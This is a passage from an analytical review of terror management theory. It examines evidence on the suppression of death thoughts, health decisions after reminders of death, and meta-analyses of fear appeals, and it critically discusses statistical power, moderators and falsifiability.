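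A floor effect also makes suppression hard to detect, because students who already score zero can't score lower. This is much less of a problem in the fragment task, where students who had written about dental pain produced enough death words to leave room for a drop.

Lishner and Groves compare the reminder of death to a heated plate. An experimenter who makes a plate slightly warmer can reliably change how warm people say it feels without causing pain, but this does not show that heat has nothing to do with pain. Similarly, writing two answers about death might reliably lead people to produce a few more death words without bringing death to mind strongly enough to make them defend their worldview.

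The two questions most experiments use to remind people of death may be too weak to provoke worldview defense. That would explain why experiments can detect more death-related words but no worldview defense. But most published experiments used these questions, often with small groups, and reported large effects. If the questions are too weak, those effects need another explanation. As Lishner and Groves acknowledge, many of the studies that failed to find worldview defense didn't measure death-thought accessibility, so nobody can check whether their reminders were strong enough.

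Rife and colleagues also collected their data during the COVID-19 pandemic, over about a year from spring 2020. They suggest that the pandemic made death easier to think of and so may have inflated their effects. Lishner and Groves doubt this, because students surrounded by news of illness and death might have become practiced at managing such thoughts, which would have weakened the reminder's effect. Either is possible. Constant reminders of death outside the study would also affect students who wrote about dental pain, which should shrink the difference between them and students who wrote about death. It is harder to see how those reminders would make death words decline over a few minutes among people who would otherwise have shown a rise.

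The delay may also have been too short. Reading a short article and answering four questions may take less time than people need to stop suppressing a thought. That would explain why there was no rebound, but not why death words were more common before the delay than after it.

### A brain study of suppression

In *Emotional responses to mortality salience*, Huang, Du and Qu (2021) claim to find suppression in the brain's electrical activity. They recruited 61 students in China and analyzed data from 53, after excluding one who gave the same answer throughout and seven with poor recordings. Of these, 27 had written about death and 26 about watching television. The students then judged whether words on a screen were emotional while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Some words related to fear ("afraid"), some to anxiety ("nervous"), and some were neutral ("simple").

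Huang and colleagues measured two brain responses to words. The P1 occurs about a tenth of a second after a word appears, and they used it as a sign of attention. Fear words produced a larger P1 than anxiety words among students who had written about death, but not in the other group. The N400 occurs about 0.3 to 0.45 seconds after the word and is larger when a word is harder to process. It was larger in the students who had written about death. Huang and colleagues concluded that the reminder of death aroused fear and anxiety, which the students then suppressed.

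The recordings don't show this clearly. If students were suppressing fear and anxiety, the N400 should have risen more for fear and anxiety words than for neutral ones. The averages differ in that direction, but the difference was not significant (p = .15). The students who had written about death also judged the words about 50 milliseconds faster, which is odd if they found them harder to process, although this difference disappeared when the analysis took gender into account.

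Even a clear result would have left the hypothesis mostly untested. None of the words were about death, and Huang and colleagues didn't vary the time between the reminder and the task. The whole session took 35 minutes, so many of the judgments probably came after suppression should have ended. The control group wrote about television, so the differences could also come from writing about something unpleasant, rather than about death in particular.

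### Could people be trying and failing?

Rife and colleagues count their results as evidence against the idea that people initially suppress thoughts of death. But they measured how easily death words came to mind, and a person can try to suppress a thought and fail.

The writing task itself could also hide some suppression. Its second question asks what will happen to people as they physically die, and many answers probably include "dead", "grave" or "buried", three of the six possible death words on the fragment task. People think of a word more easily when they have just used it. Students might therefore have scored higher right after writing even if they had been trying to put death out of mind, because their effort only partly canceled this effect.

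A better control would help show whether people push thoughts of death out of mind. Rife and colleagues compared how many death words people produced after writing about either death or dental pain. They suggest also measuring how easily other concepts come to mind after people write about them. If writing about toothache made "dentist" and "drill" much more accessible than writing about death made "grave" and "coffin", that would suggest people were suppressing thoughts of death. If the increases were similar, death would look like an ordinary topic that fades from mind when people read about something else, such as a hotel.

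Distraction might also explain Rife and colleagues' result. Students who took part online, without an experimenter in the room, may have been watching television or answering messages. In the load experiments, Arndt and colleagues found that busy people had more death words at first and fewer later, and Rife and colleagues found the same pattern. If distraction is the cause, students given a memory task should show the opposite pattern from students kept free of distraction. This explanation is a guess until someone tests it with a large sample.

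Supporters have to be careful not to count every result as support. According to *Measuring American adults' perceptions about human existence*, Park and Pyszczynski found the usual low score after a reminder of death, and interpreted a high score among people who had meditated as a sign that the meditators had overcome suppression. If a low score means suppression, and a high score means either acceptance of death or too much distraction to suppress the thought, no score can count against the hypothesis.

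*Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* (2025), a second commentary in the same journal, is harsher. It calls the hypothesis a post hoc assumption, introduced to justify finding effects only after a delay, and warns that ignoring the contrary results "trends toward degenerative science." The hypothesis's origin matters less than the commentary suggests, because Arndt and colleagues derived a new prediction from the hypothesis and tested it. The contrary results matter a good deal. FORRT's atlas of replications correctly records the 22-laboratory study as a success, but the finding it reproduced contradicted the theory.

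Research on suppressing thoughts in general doesn't settle the matter. In *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* (2023), researchers trained people to stop imagining things they feared. Right after training, people with more intense fears showed larger drops in how vivid the suppressed fears were. Three months later, the suppressed fears had not rebounded, although they had faded no more than fears people hadn't practiced suppressing. People can evidently push some frightening thoughts aside without making them stronger. But these people had instructions and practice, and the follow-up came after three months, whereas thoughts of death are supposed to return within a few minutes.

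The failure to find a rebound is probably the bigger problem for the theory. Distal defenses require thoughts of death to stay accessible after people stop attending to them, but the reminder's effect on the fragment task had nearly disappeared by then. Denial of vulnerability doesn't depend on a rebound, because it should happen while people are still thinking about death. People who can't stop thinking about it may have more reason to persuade themselves that death isn't a threat to them yet.

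## How do people respond to health risks when they are thinking about death?

In most experiments, people who have just written about their own death say they will look after themselves better, for example by using sunscreen or exercising more. Those who are pessimistic about their health may instead lose faith in precautions. Psychologists explain both reactions with the terror management health model, but it is hard to say what result would prove the model wrong.

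### The model's three propositions

In *The Implications of Death for Health* (2008), Goldenberg and Arndt present the model as three propositions, two of which apply proximal and distal defenses to health. In her article for ISSEP, Goldenberg gives the example of someone who learns that their blood pressure is high and decides to eat less salt. This is a proximal defense, as is deciding that high blood pressure isn't dangerous.

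Distal defenses depend on what supports a person's self-esteem. Someone who takes pride in being fit may exercise more, while someone who takes pride in a tan may sunbathe more.

The last proposition is that paying close attention to their bodies makes it harder for people to feel that they are more than animals that die, a feeling their symbolic defenses depend on. Goldenberg and Arndt therefore suggest that people avoid some health checks because the checks are so physical, as well as because they fear the result.

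Researchers seem to have added healthy action to the list of proximal defenses fairly late. The short summary *Proximal and Distal Defense* mentions only removing thoughts of death and distorting one's beliefs. In *Death Can Be Good for Your Health* (2003), Arndt and his colleagues write that nobody had yet shown that healthy intentions could work as a terror management defense. The addition is reasonable, since starting to exercise makes an early death less likely. But a theory about how people avoid facing death now also covers people who face it and take precautions.

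### Sunscreen and exercise

Routledge, Arndt and Goldenberg (2004), in *A Time to Tan*, studied women who said that being tan raised their self-esteem. In Study 1, each woman wrote about either death or dental pain, then rated from 1 to 9 how much she would like to buy and use strong sunscreens that day. Some women gave their ratings immediately, and others after a distracting task. Among those who answered immediately, women who had written about death were more interested in sunscreen than women who had written about dental pain. Among those who were distracted first, the women who had written about death were less interested.

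This reversal is the best evidence for the model. It is easy to guess that a reminder of death makes people more careful, but much less obvious that it makes them less careful a few minutes later. If the reminder had simply worn off, the two groups would have ended up about the same.

Later experiments by Goldenberg and her colleagues suggest that the effect depends on what people find attractive. Women read a fashion article with the message "bronze is beautiful," one with the message "pale is pretty," or one that didn't mention skin tone. After a delay, a reminder of death increased intentions to sunbathe among women who had read that bronze is beautiful, reduced them among women who had read that pale is pretty, and made no difference to the rest. At Clearwater Beach in Florida, a subtle reminder of death combined with the "pale is pretty" message made people more likely to choose a strong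 sunscreen as a free gift. The beach experiment recorded what people took, while most of these studies asked only what they intended to do.

Arndt and his colleagues found a similar pattern for exercise. Right after a reminder of death, people in general intended to exercise more, but after a delay, only those whose self-esteem depended on fitness did (summarized in Fairlamb, Cinnirella and Iahr, 2022, *The proximal and distal effects of mortality salience on COVID‐19‐related health perceptions*).

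The immediate results don't require terror management theory. Someone who has just spent several minutes imagining their own death may plan to exercise for the same reason they would after a worrying conversation with a doctor. The model's more distinctive claim is about what happens after a delay. It has the same problem as the claim about worldview defense, because in Rife and colleagues' study the reminder of death had almost no effect on death words after the delay.

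### Who acts and who doesn't

According to Arndt and Goldenberg's *Where Health and Death Intersect* (2017), people who are consciously thinking about death form healthy intentions if they believe a precaution will work and have the resources to cope with the threat. Otherwise, they are more likely to avoid the subject or deny the risk. Such conditions are called moderators because they change the size or direction of an effect.

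*Predicting Proximal Health Responses to Reminders of Death* (2006) reports two experiments. In Study 1, people who tended to cope with problems constructively intended more strongly to live healthily right after a reminder of death, but not after a delay. In Study 2, people who were optimistic about their health intended more strongly to check for breast cancer right after the reminder.

In *Examining the Terror Management Health Model*, Cooper, Goldenberg and Arndt (2010) found that the effect of a reminder of death on people's intentions to prevent skin cancer depended on two beliefs. One was response efficacy, the belief that the preventive behavior works, and the other was health optimism, the expectation that one's own health checks will turn out well. These beliefs made a difference only while people were still consciously thinking about death.

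Cooper and colleagues also tested two other explanations. The two beliefs did not have the same influence when people were made to think about uncertainty, which is evidence against the rival theory that death reminders work by making people feel uncertain. The beliefs also lacked this influence on decisions about dental care, where lives are not at stake. Both are null results, so they are persuasive only if the experiments had enough participants to detect an effect.

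Other health psychologists had already argued that frightened people protect themselves if they think protection works and avoid the subject if they don't. Cooper and colleagues' result suggests that when people think about death in particular, whether they think protection works has more influence on what they do.

There is also a simpler explanation for why some people neglect their health. According to *The Relationship Between Perceived Uncontrollable Mortality Risk and Health Effort*, people who think they are likely to die from causes beyond their control put less effort into staying healthy. A pooled analysis of the three available studies found a medium-sized association. This needn't be a defense against fear, because giving up cigarettes makes little sense to someone who doesn't expect to live long enough to benefit. But the studies are correlational, so poor health might cause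 both the low effort and the pessimism.

### Cancer and the body

Cancer itself reminds many people of death. *Perceptions of Cancer as a Death Sentence* analyzes a US survey of 7,674 adults from 2007 and 2008. In the survey, 61.6 percent saw cancer as a death sentence, and 36 percent said they avoided seeing their doctor. The survey can't show that one caused the other.

*Cancer and the Threat of Death* (Arndt, Cook and colleagues, 2007) tested what happens when people can't put the connection between cancer and death out of mind. In Study 5, participants thought about cancer, and some of them also did a demanding mental task, as in the earlier load experiments. Those who did the task had weaker intentions to examine themselves for cancer.

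If the researchers' explanation is right, suppressing thoughts of death can be good for people's health. A woman who has put aside the idea that cancer kills may see a self-examination as routine, while one who can't stop thinking about it may avoid the examination. Another possible explanation is that people doing a demanding task are less inclined to make plans.

Goldenberg's ISSEP article describes three experiments on breast examinations that she and her colleagues ran to test the proposition about the body. In the first, women wrote about death or another topic, then read an article about either how similar humans are to animals or human cultural achievements. Among women who read about the similarity to animals, writing about death reduced their willingness to examine their breasts, however worried they were about breast cancer. In the next experiment, women who had been thinking about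 their animal nature spent less time practicing an examination on a realistic model.

The last experiment tested whether discomfort was the cause. Women aged 35 or over drank water that supposedly contained a herbal additive. The researchers told some that the drink was energizing and might cause mild anxiety, and others that it was calming and might cause drowsiness. The women then examined their own breasts in a private room. Those reminded of their animal nature spent less time in the room if they thought the drink was calming, but not if they thought it was energizing. Women who could blame their unease on the drink apparently felt less need to leave.

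This is a clever test of whether discomfort drives people away, but it doesn't show that the discomfort comes from fear of death. The researchers manipulated how much women thought about being animals, and that thought might be unpleasant during an intimate examination because of embarrassment or disgust.

### Do older people respond differently?

Older people have more reason to think about their health but fewer years to gain from improving it. Two papers compared age groups and reached opposite conclusions: *Proximal and distal effects of mortality salience* (2005) and *The effects of age and death awareness on intentions for healthy behaviours* (2014). The 2005 paper tested immediate and delayed effects in separate samples of 164 and 251 people. The next table shows how a reminder of death changed people's willingness to do healthy things in each paper.

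| Group | Right after the reminder | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2005: young | more willing | no change |
| 2005: middle-aged | more willing | more willing |
| 2005: older | tended to be less willing | more willing if low in self-esteem, otherwise no change |
| 2014: aged 18 to 30 and aged 60 to 89 | more willing | less willing |

The older participants in the 2005 paper seem to fit the idea that people near the end of life respond to thoughts of death by giving up on precautions or avoiding the subject. But older participants in the 2014 paper responded just as younger people did. The results after a delay also disagree. Differences in what each group's self-esteem depended on could explain this, but they would have to be measured.

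In *The association between death anxiety and nutrition awareness in elderly hospitalized patients*, a correlational study, patients who were more anxious about death paid more attention to nutrition. Perhaps serious illness made them both more anxious and more careful about food. There is no good evidence that thinking about death reliably makes older people neglect their health.

### Do the effects last?

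Almost all of these experiments ended within an hour, but Morris, Goldenberg and colleagues (2018) followed people for weeks in *The Enduring Influence of Death on Health*. They proposed that a reminder of death doesn't have to last to have a lasting effect. In their account, it prompts people to do something that supports their self-esteem, and doing it makes the activity more important to them, so they do it again.

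In Study 1, 282 students wrote about either death or failing an exam, filled in a mood questionnaire and rode an exercise bike for as long as they liked. Two weeks later, they reported how much they had exercised since.

Students who had written about death reported 271 minutes of exercise, and the others reported 226, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. Both groups had reported 269 minutes for the two weeks before the experiment, so the reminder may have prevented a decline but didn't increase exercise. Morris and colleagues suggest that students normally exercise less as a semester goes on.

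Only 147 of the 282 students answered the follow-up. Morris and colleagues estimated the missing answers from students' answers at the first session, and report that the results were similar without the estimates. They also looked at the data after one semester before deciding to collect more, which can increase the risk of a false positive, although they say the extra data didn't change which results were significant.

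The bike result is more of a problem for the model. Students had completed the usual delay before they got on, so the death reminder should have made them ride more. It made no difference to how long or how far they rode, or how many calories they burned. Morris and colleagues plausibly suggest that students may not have dressed for exercise or may have had plans afterward. Still, the effect appeared in the exercise students later reported, not in the only exercise the researchers measured themselves.

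Another analysis covered the 62 students who had answered questions about fitness and self-esteem beforehand. Students whose self-esteem depended heavily on fitness exercised 544 minutes more if they had written about death. This difference is more than twice the control group's average total, which suggests that much of it is noise. Morris and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

Study 2 involved 256 students who smoked, most of them ten or fewer cigarettes a day. They wrote about death or dental pain and then, after a delay, pictured either an unhealthy smoker or a typical smoker of their own age. The researchers expected that picturing an unhealthy smoker would make smoking seem like a poor source of self-esteem. About three weeks later, the students reported how often they had tried to quit or cut down, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (six or more times).

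| Smoker they pictured | Wrote about death | Wrote about dental pain |
|---|---|---|
| Unhealthy | 3.95 | 3.06 |
| Typical | 3.85 | 4.15 |

Morris and colleagues found that writing about death increased attempts to quit among students who then pictured an unhealthy smoker (p = .02). But students who had written about death made about as many attempts whichever smoker they pictured. The difference comes mostly from the low score (3.06) of students who pictured an unhealthy smoker after writing about dental pain. As Morris and colleagues acknowledge, picturing an unhealthy smoker may have discouraged these students from quitting, in which case writing about death only offset that harm.

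Other results from Study 2 are weak. The reminder had no detectable effect on students' intentions to quit at the first session, or on how much the remaining smokers smoked three weeks later. Only 165 students completed all three sessions, and without estimated answers for those who didn't respond, the reminder's effect no longer depended significantly on the picture. Morris and colleagues attribute this to the smaller sample, which may be right. But if the finding depends on those estimates, the study needs to be repeated with fewer missing answers.

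### The COVID-19 pandemic

In 2020, Emily Courtney, Goldenberg and Pat Boyd applied the model to the COVID pandemic. They expected news of the rising death toll to lead some people to play down the danger and others to wash their hands, wear masks and keep their distance. They also argued that individualist values can work against health advice once people are no longer consciously thinking about death. The ISSEP article cites Boris Johnson shaking hands with COVID patients, and Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro comparing the virus to flu, as examples of denial. These are weak examples, because politicians may play down a disease to protect the economy or their popularity whether or not they fear death.

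Courtney and her colleagues then ran two experiments. In each, they first had people search a paragraph for words such as "we" and "ours," to put them in a collective frame of mind, or "I" and "my," to put them in an individual one. In the first experiment, during the first US peak of the pandemic, a reminder of death from COVID-19 increased intentions to follow health advice among people in a collective frame of mind, but not among those in an individual one. In the second, on November 12, 2020, just after Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their vaccine was about 90 percent effective, a reminder of death reduced intentions to get vaccinated among people in an individual frame of mind and made no difference among those in a collective one.

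In both experiments, death reminders had a better effect on people who were thinking collectively. In the first, the reminder made those people more careful, while in the second it made the other group less careful. Predicting the effect of mentioning death in a public health campaign would require knowing which of these results to expect.

Fairlamb and colleagues ran two larger experiments online between March and June 2021. Before reminding anyone of death, they measured people's optimism about their own health with statements such as "I am healthier than most people I know." In Study 1, 444 people wrote about death or physical pain and then rated how vulnerable they were to COVID-19, either immediately or after more than 50 unrelated questions.

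Fairlamb and colleagues predicted that a reminder of death would make optimists feel less vulnerable and pessimists feel more vulnerable. Among optimists who answered immediately, the reminder lowered vulnerability ratings by about 0.8 points on a nine-point scale (p = .016). Pessimists rated themselves slightly more vulnerable, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .32). The reminder didn't change how serious people thought the disease was.

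This is perhaps the most direct evidence from the pandemic that a reminder of death makes people deny their vulnerability, but Fairlamb and colleagues point out that optimists may instead have felt less vulnerable because they intended to take precautions. Someone who has just decided to wear a mask is right to think they are at less risk.

In Study 2, on attitudes toward masks, half of the 504 participants answered questions about their fear of death, and the other half rated general statements about life. Among pessimists who answered the mask questions right away, thinking about death lowered the belief that masks work by about 0.9 points out of nine and reduced interest in choosing a protective mask. Optimists became more interested in a protective mask. After a delay, people whose self-esteem depended on their appearance became more interested in a mask that looked good.

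The pattern is close to what the model predicts, but the evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests. The main test in each study was whether the reminder's effect depended on the combination of optimism and timing, and each time the result was p = .033. If the true effects are as large as estimated, a repeat of the same size would reach significance only a little more than half the time. Similar tests for choosing a protective mask and an attractive mask fell short of significance (p = .09 and p = .10).

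### What result would count against the model?

Terror management theory can accommodate several different responses to a health risk after people are reminded of death. If people say they are at little risk, supporters can call it denial. If they plan precautions, that is also a proximal defense, and if they change the subject, they are suppressing the thought. The model is also compatible with no response, because Morris and colleagues write that awareness of death doesn't invariably influence health decisions but "has the potential to do so."

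Pyszczynski and colleagues go further in their article on the pandemic, arguing that fear of death drives people's attitudes to the virus whether they consider it a major threat or a minor inconvenience. They say people respond to this fear by binge-watching television, overeating, blaming the danger on a conspiracy or following medical advice. They may be right, but people's behavior in the pandemic can't show it, because someone who wasn't afraid of death would also have done some of these things.

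Moderators can solve this problem if researchers choose them before seeing the results. If the model predicts that optimists will take precautions and pessimists won't, then careful pessimists and careless optimists count against it. Terror management researchers have used optimism, coping style, response efficacy, age, self-esteem and neuroticism, among others. A researcher who tests each of six unrelated moderators both immediately and after a delay has about a 46 percent chance of finding at least one significant result, even if reminders of death have no effect.

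Researchers also need to measure the moderator before the death reminder, because the reminder may change it. In Fairlamb and colleagues' second experiment, thinking about death lowered pessimists' belief that masks work. According to the model, this belief, called response efficacy, determines whether people act, but here it was partly a result of the reminder. If an experimenter had measured it only afterward, people who already doubted masks would have seemed to be refusing to wear them.

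Choosing a moderator in advance is not enough if it can predict opposite things. Optimism was associated with greater willingness to check for breast cancer in 2006, but with lower perceived vulnerability to COVID-19 in 2021. Fairlamb and colleagues sensibly reconcile the two findings by suggesting that optimists think both that they are at less risk and that precautions work. But the first belief makes people less likely to take a precaution and the second makes them more likely, so researchers must also say in advance which they expect to have the stronger effect.

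The fear results from the same experiments show how easily researchers can go wrong without a fixed plan. In Study 1, pessimists seemed more afraid right after the death reminder, although the evidence was weak. In Study 2, the standard fear scale showed no significant pattern like this. Fairlamb and colleagues then analyzed only the three items on the scale that closely matched the Study 1 questions, and found a significant pattern (p = .018). They had a good reason to prefer these items, but readers can't tell whether they would have looked for a better measure if the full scale had shown the pattern.

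A better experiment would randomly assign people to hear that a precaution is effective or useless, remind half of them of death, and immediately measure how vulnerable they feel and what they intend to do. According to the model, the reminder should lead people with an effective precaution to take it, and people without one to deny that they are at risk. It would count against the model if people denied the risk just as much when they had an effective precaution.

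### How much has been checked?

There seems to be no preregistered test of the terror management health model and no meta-analysis of its experiments. Goldenberg or Arndt co-wrote the studies on tanning, fitness, cancer, skin cancer prevention, exercise and smoking. Fairlamb and colleagues come closest to an independent check, and they describe their experiments as the most highly powered test of the model. But Fairlamb had previously worked with Courtney, and the experiments tested new predictions instead of retesting old ones. Nobody seems to have repeated the sunscreen experiment exactly with a large sample.

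Recent related work gives some reason for caution. *Do salient social norms moderate mortality salience effects* (2023) is a meta-analysis of experiments on whether reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds, an idea similar to the one behind Goldenberg's "pale is pretty" experiments. It recommends preregistered experiments with many participants and more specific theories about when the effect should occur. *Subliminal mortality salience does not increase physical strength output*, a double-blind trial, found no effect on people's strength from death reminders shown too briefly to notice, although strength is only loosely related to health.

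There is even less research on people who are actually in danger of dying. *Applying terror management theory to patients with life-threatening illness*, a systematic review that searched the literature up to May 2022, found only six original studies. One analyzed interviews with, and published accounts by, 17 cancer survivors and 3 partners or caregivers. Most of what psychologists know about how thoughts of death affect health decisions comes from students and online volunteers who spent a few minutes thinking about death.

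## Do people play down threatening health news without a reminder of death?

The experiments so far began by making people think about death, but people more often learn of a threat to their health from a test result or a warning. Psychologists outside terror management theory have studied how people respond to such news. People seem to accept unwelcome results more slowly than welcome ones and to rate their own risks as below average, though both can be reasonable. Frightening messages usually make people more willing to protect themselves.

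### A test strip that never changed color

In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez published experiments on how people treat evidence they would prefer not to believe. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes a newspaper article in which the psychologist Dan Gilbert described two of them.

In one experiment, Ditto and Lopez told people that they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it turned green. The researchers told some people that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color, which was good news for the first group and bad news for the second. According to Gilbert, the people who got bad news waited "a lot longer" before accepting the result.

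Like Quattrone and Tversky's cold-water experiment, this one measured behavior. It also shows a milder reaction than the word "denial" suggests, because people waited longer for the strip to show that they were healthy rather than insisting that they were.

In the other experiment, people also searched longer when the evidence pointed to a conclusion they didn't want, even though no one's life was at stake. Participants judged a student's intelligence from information on cards, which they turned over one at a time until they reached a firm conclusion. The information was strongly unfavorable, and participants who liked the student turned over more cards than those who disliked the student. A supporter of terror management theory could argue that a test for a dangerous condition is itself a reminder of death, but this result makes that less convincing as a full explanation.

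### When doubting bad news is reasonable

Someone who feels well has good reason to doubt a bad test result. Suppose that 5 percent of people have a deficiency and that a test is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not a person has it. Of 1,000 people, 50 have the deficiency, and 45 of them get a bad result. Of the 950 who don't, 95 get a bad result by mistake. So only 45 of the 140 people with bad results have the deficiency.

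| What the person knows | Chance of having the deficiency |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| One good result | 0.6% |
| One bad result | 32% |
| Two bad results, with independent errors | 81% |

A person who accepts a good result at once and repeats the test after a bad one is behaving sensibly. The same reasoning applies to the paper strip, since most people presumably expected to be healthy. Those who had heard that green meant healthy expected the strip to turn green, and when it didn't, they might well have wondered whether it needed another minute. The others expected no change and saw none.

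Unless people have reason to distrust the source, bad news should raise their estimate of the risk at least slightly, and never lower it. *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain* argues that cases of people moving away from the evidence are rare, and that in most other experiments on biased belief, a person who weighed the evidence correctly could produce the same results. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, similarly stress that measuring bias requires a model of what an unbiased person would conclude.

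The enzyme test doesn't show how much of the extra waiting came from hope and how much from expectation. An experimenter could separate them by telling half the participants that the deficiency is rare and the other half that most people have it. Everyone would still hope to be healthy, but the second group wouldn't expect it. If they also waited longer for good news, hope would be the better explanation. The experiment on the student's intelligence comes closer to isolating hope, because liking someone is poor evidence that they are clever, though people often assume that someone likable has other good qualities.

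### Can most people be below average?

The psychologist Neil Weinstein reported in 1980 that people tend to think they are less likely than others like them to suffer misfortune. He called this unrealistic optimism. It looks like good evidence for denial of vulnerability, because a whole group can't be at less risk than its own average.

In 2011, Harris and Hahn argued that the pattern can arise from the statistics of the measure, even if nobody is biased. A simple example shows how. Suppose that one person in five smokes, and that a disease will strike 16 percent of smokers and 1 percent of everyone else. The average risk is 4 percent. A smoker's risk is four times the average, and a nonsmoker's is a quarter of it. Now ask everyone to rate their own risk on a scale from −3 (far below average) to +3 (far above average). If they all know these figures, smokers might choose +2 and nonsmokers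 −2. The average rating is then:

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.2

The group looks optimistic even though every member is right about their own risk. Measured in percentage points, the risks balance, because one smoker at 12 points above average cancels out four nonsmokers who are each 3 points below, but the rating scale doesn't preserve these percentage-point differences.

Small samples add to the problem. If a disease strikes one person in 100, about 74 percent of randomly chosen groups of 30 contain nobody who will get it. Members of such a group who have some idea of their own health could be right to think they are safer than average.

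People may still misjudge their risks, but rating them below average isn't enough to show it. One way to tell is to ask about misfortunes that happen to most people. The arithmetic can then make accurate people look pessimistic, whereas people who are denying danger should look optimistic about common misfortunes as well as rare ones.

The experiments on emotionality and life expectancy avoid this difficulty because any quirk of the scale should affect both groups about equally. Fairlamb and colleagues' measure of health optimism is more susceptible to it because it asks people to compare themselves with others.

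### Do frightening messages backfire?

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into following advice, for example by describing what smoking does to the lungs. In 1953, the psychologists Janis and Feshbach identified several ways people fend off such messages. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, people may avoid thinking about the subject, turn against whoever is warning them, or resort to "defensive avoidance", which includes forgetting the message and denying or minimizing the threat. Psychologists therefore described something close to denial of vulnerability 33 years before terror management theory.

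Fear appeals tend to persuade people, which suggests that playing down threatening health news is not the usual reaction. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled results from 248 samples, with 27,372 people in total, comparing those who received a frightening message with those who received a milder one or none. The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior an average of 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35).

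Any defenses people have against frightening messages don't work quickly enough to prevent fear. In the 71 samples that measured fear, these messages raised it by a full standard deviation. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) found an even larger rise, equivalent to about 1.7 standard deviations, among people who saw warnings about dangerous driving.

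Fear rose much more than willingness to act. Defensiveness could explain part of that gap, but alarming someone for a few minutes is also easier than changing their habits.

Two other results from Tannenbaum and colleagues bear on denial. In the 21 samples that compared strong messages with moderate ones, the strong messages did 0.05 standard deviations worse, with a margin of error from −0.34 to 0.24. This shows no sign of the drop in effectiveness we would expect if people resisted the most frightening news most, though the margin leaves room for a modest one. Messages that emphasized both the reader's personal risk and the severity of the harm had an effect of 0.39, compared with 0.12 for messages that emphasized neither. If people habitually told themselves "that won't happen to me", stressing that it could should do little good.

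The meta-analysis didn't pool people's estimates of their own risk. Someone could start using sunscreen while still believing that they would never have got skin cancer. The results show that denial doesn't usually stop people from following the advice, but they don't rule out denial.

The effects also vary widely around the average. Tannenbaum and colleagues report finding no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, meaning that they identified no type of message, advice or audience for which this reliably happens. But results differ between samples far more than chance would produce. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.4. If those effects follow a bell curve, roughly one fear appeal in four or five has the opposite of its intended effect.

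### What if people think nothing will help?

Many psychologists expect fear appeals to backfire when people don't believe they can do anything about the danger. This idea came from research on persuasion, but the terror management health model gives a similar role to response efficacy, the belief that a recommended action will work.

Tannenbaum and colleagues compared messages that assured people that the advice would work, or that they could follow it, with messages that did neither. The assurance was associated with an effect twice as large, but messages without it still worked. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) used stricter criteria and included only six studies, all of which varied both the threat and the efficacy of the response and then measured behavior.

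| | Tannenbaum and colleagues | *Threatening communication* |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 248 samples | 6 studies |
| Outcome | attitudes, intentions and behavior | behavior only |
| Effect of a threat when efficacy is high | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Effect of a threat when efficacy is low | 0.21 | none found |

The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. People may know that quitting smoking prevents cancer even if a message doesn't say so, so Tannenbaum and colleagues' "low efficacy" row probably includes many people who thought the advice would work. Each of the six studies varied efficacy within a single experiment, which is better evidence of its effect, but six studies are too few to estimate that effect precisely. Behavior is also harder to change than attitudes.

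Neither analysis found that frightening people who had no good way to respond made them less careful on average. Specialists still disagree about whether to use frightening health messages. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, favors them, while critics hold that they provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. The evidence supports a narrower worry, that a frightening message may have no effect on people who see no way to avoid the threat.

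### Messages that mention death

Of the 248 samples, 89 received a message that used the word "death". Tannenbaum and colleagues used these samples to test predictions from terror management theory. According to the theory, people who have just read about death should still be using proximal defenses, so a message that mentions death should work better after a delay than immediately. The table shows the average effects, with the number of samples in brackets.

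| | Same day | 1 to 14 days later | More than 14 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message mentions death | 0.16 (70) | 0.79 (5) | 0.35 (14) |
| Message doesn't mention death | 0.34 (124) | 0.02 (18) | 0.46 (13) |

Because the margins of error overlap, Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that the prediction failed. This is a strict test, since two estimates can differ by a statistically significant amount even when their margins overlap. On the same day, messages that mentioned death did worse by 0.18 standard deviations. If the two estimates are independent, that gap is about 2.4 times its standard error, which would be unusual if there were no real difference.

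The pattern was similar for advice to give up something that supports people's self-esteem, such as tanning. Messages that mentioned death had an effect of −0.11, and those that didn't had an effect of 0.48. The theory predicts a gap in this direction, and the gap is about twice its standard error, but the 0.48 comes from only six samples.

These gaps are weak support for terror management theory. Tannenbaum and colleagues report that a regression analysis agreed with their negative conclusion. The researchers also didn't assign topics to messages at random, and a warning about drunk driving is more likely to mention death than one about flossing. Some messages that never used the word, such as those about AIDS, must have made readers think of dying anyway. Even at face value, the same-day effect is positive (0.16), so people who had just read about death still moved toward the advice, though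 less far.

Of the messages that mentioned death, those in Shehryar and Hunt's 2005 experiments on drunk driving backfired most, although a few messages that didn't mention death backfired as much or more. Among people committed to driving drunk, the message about death moved attitudes 1.07 standard deviations in the wrong direction in one study. In another, it moved them 1.17 in the wrong direction after a delay, but not immediately. The theory predicts this pattern for distal defenses, but the second study had only 25 people in each of these comparisons, and the margin of error on 1.17 is about 0.85.

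### Death as one threat among several

If people resist bad news whether or not it concerns death, fear of death may be only one of the things that make them defensive. Hart (2014) takes this view in *Toward an Integrative Theory of Psychological Defense*, accepting that reminders of death make people defend their worldview and self-esteem but pointing out that other threats do too, at least sometimes. In experiments, people became defensive after reading nonsensical word pairs, feeling powerless, or imagining separation from a loved one.

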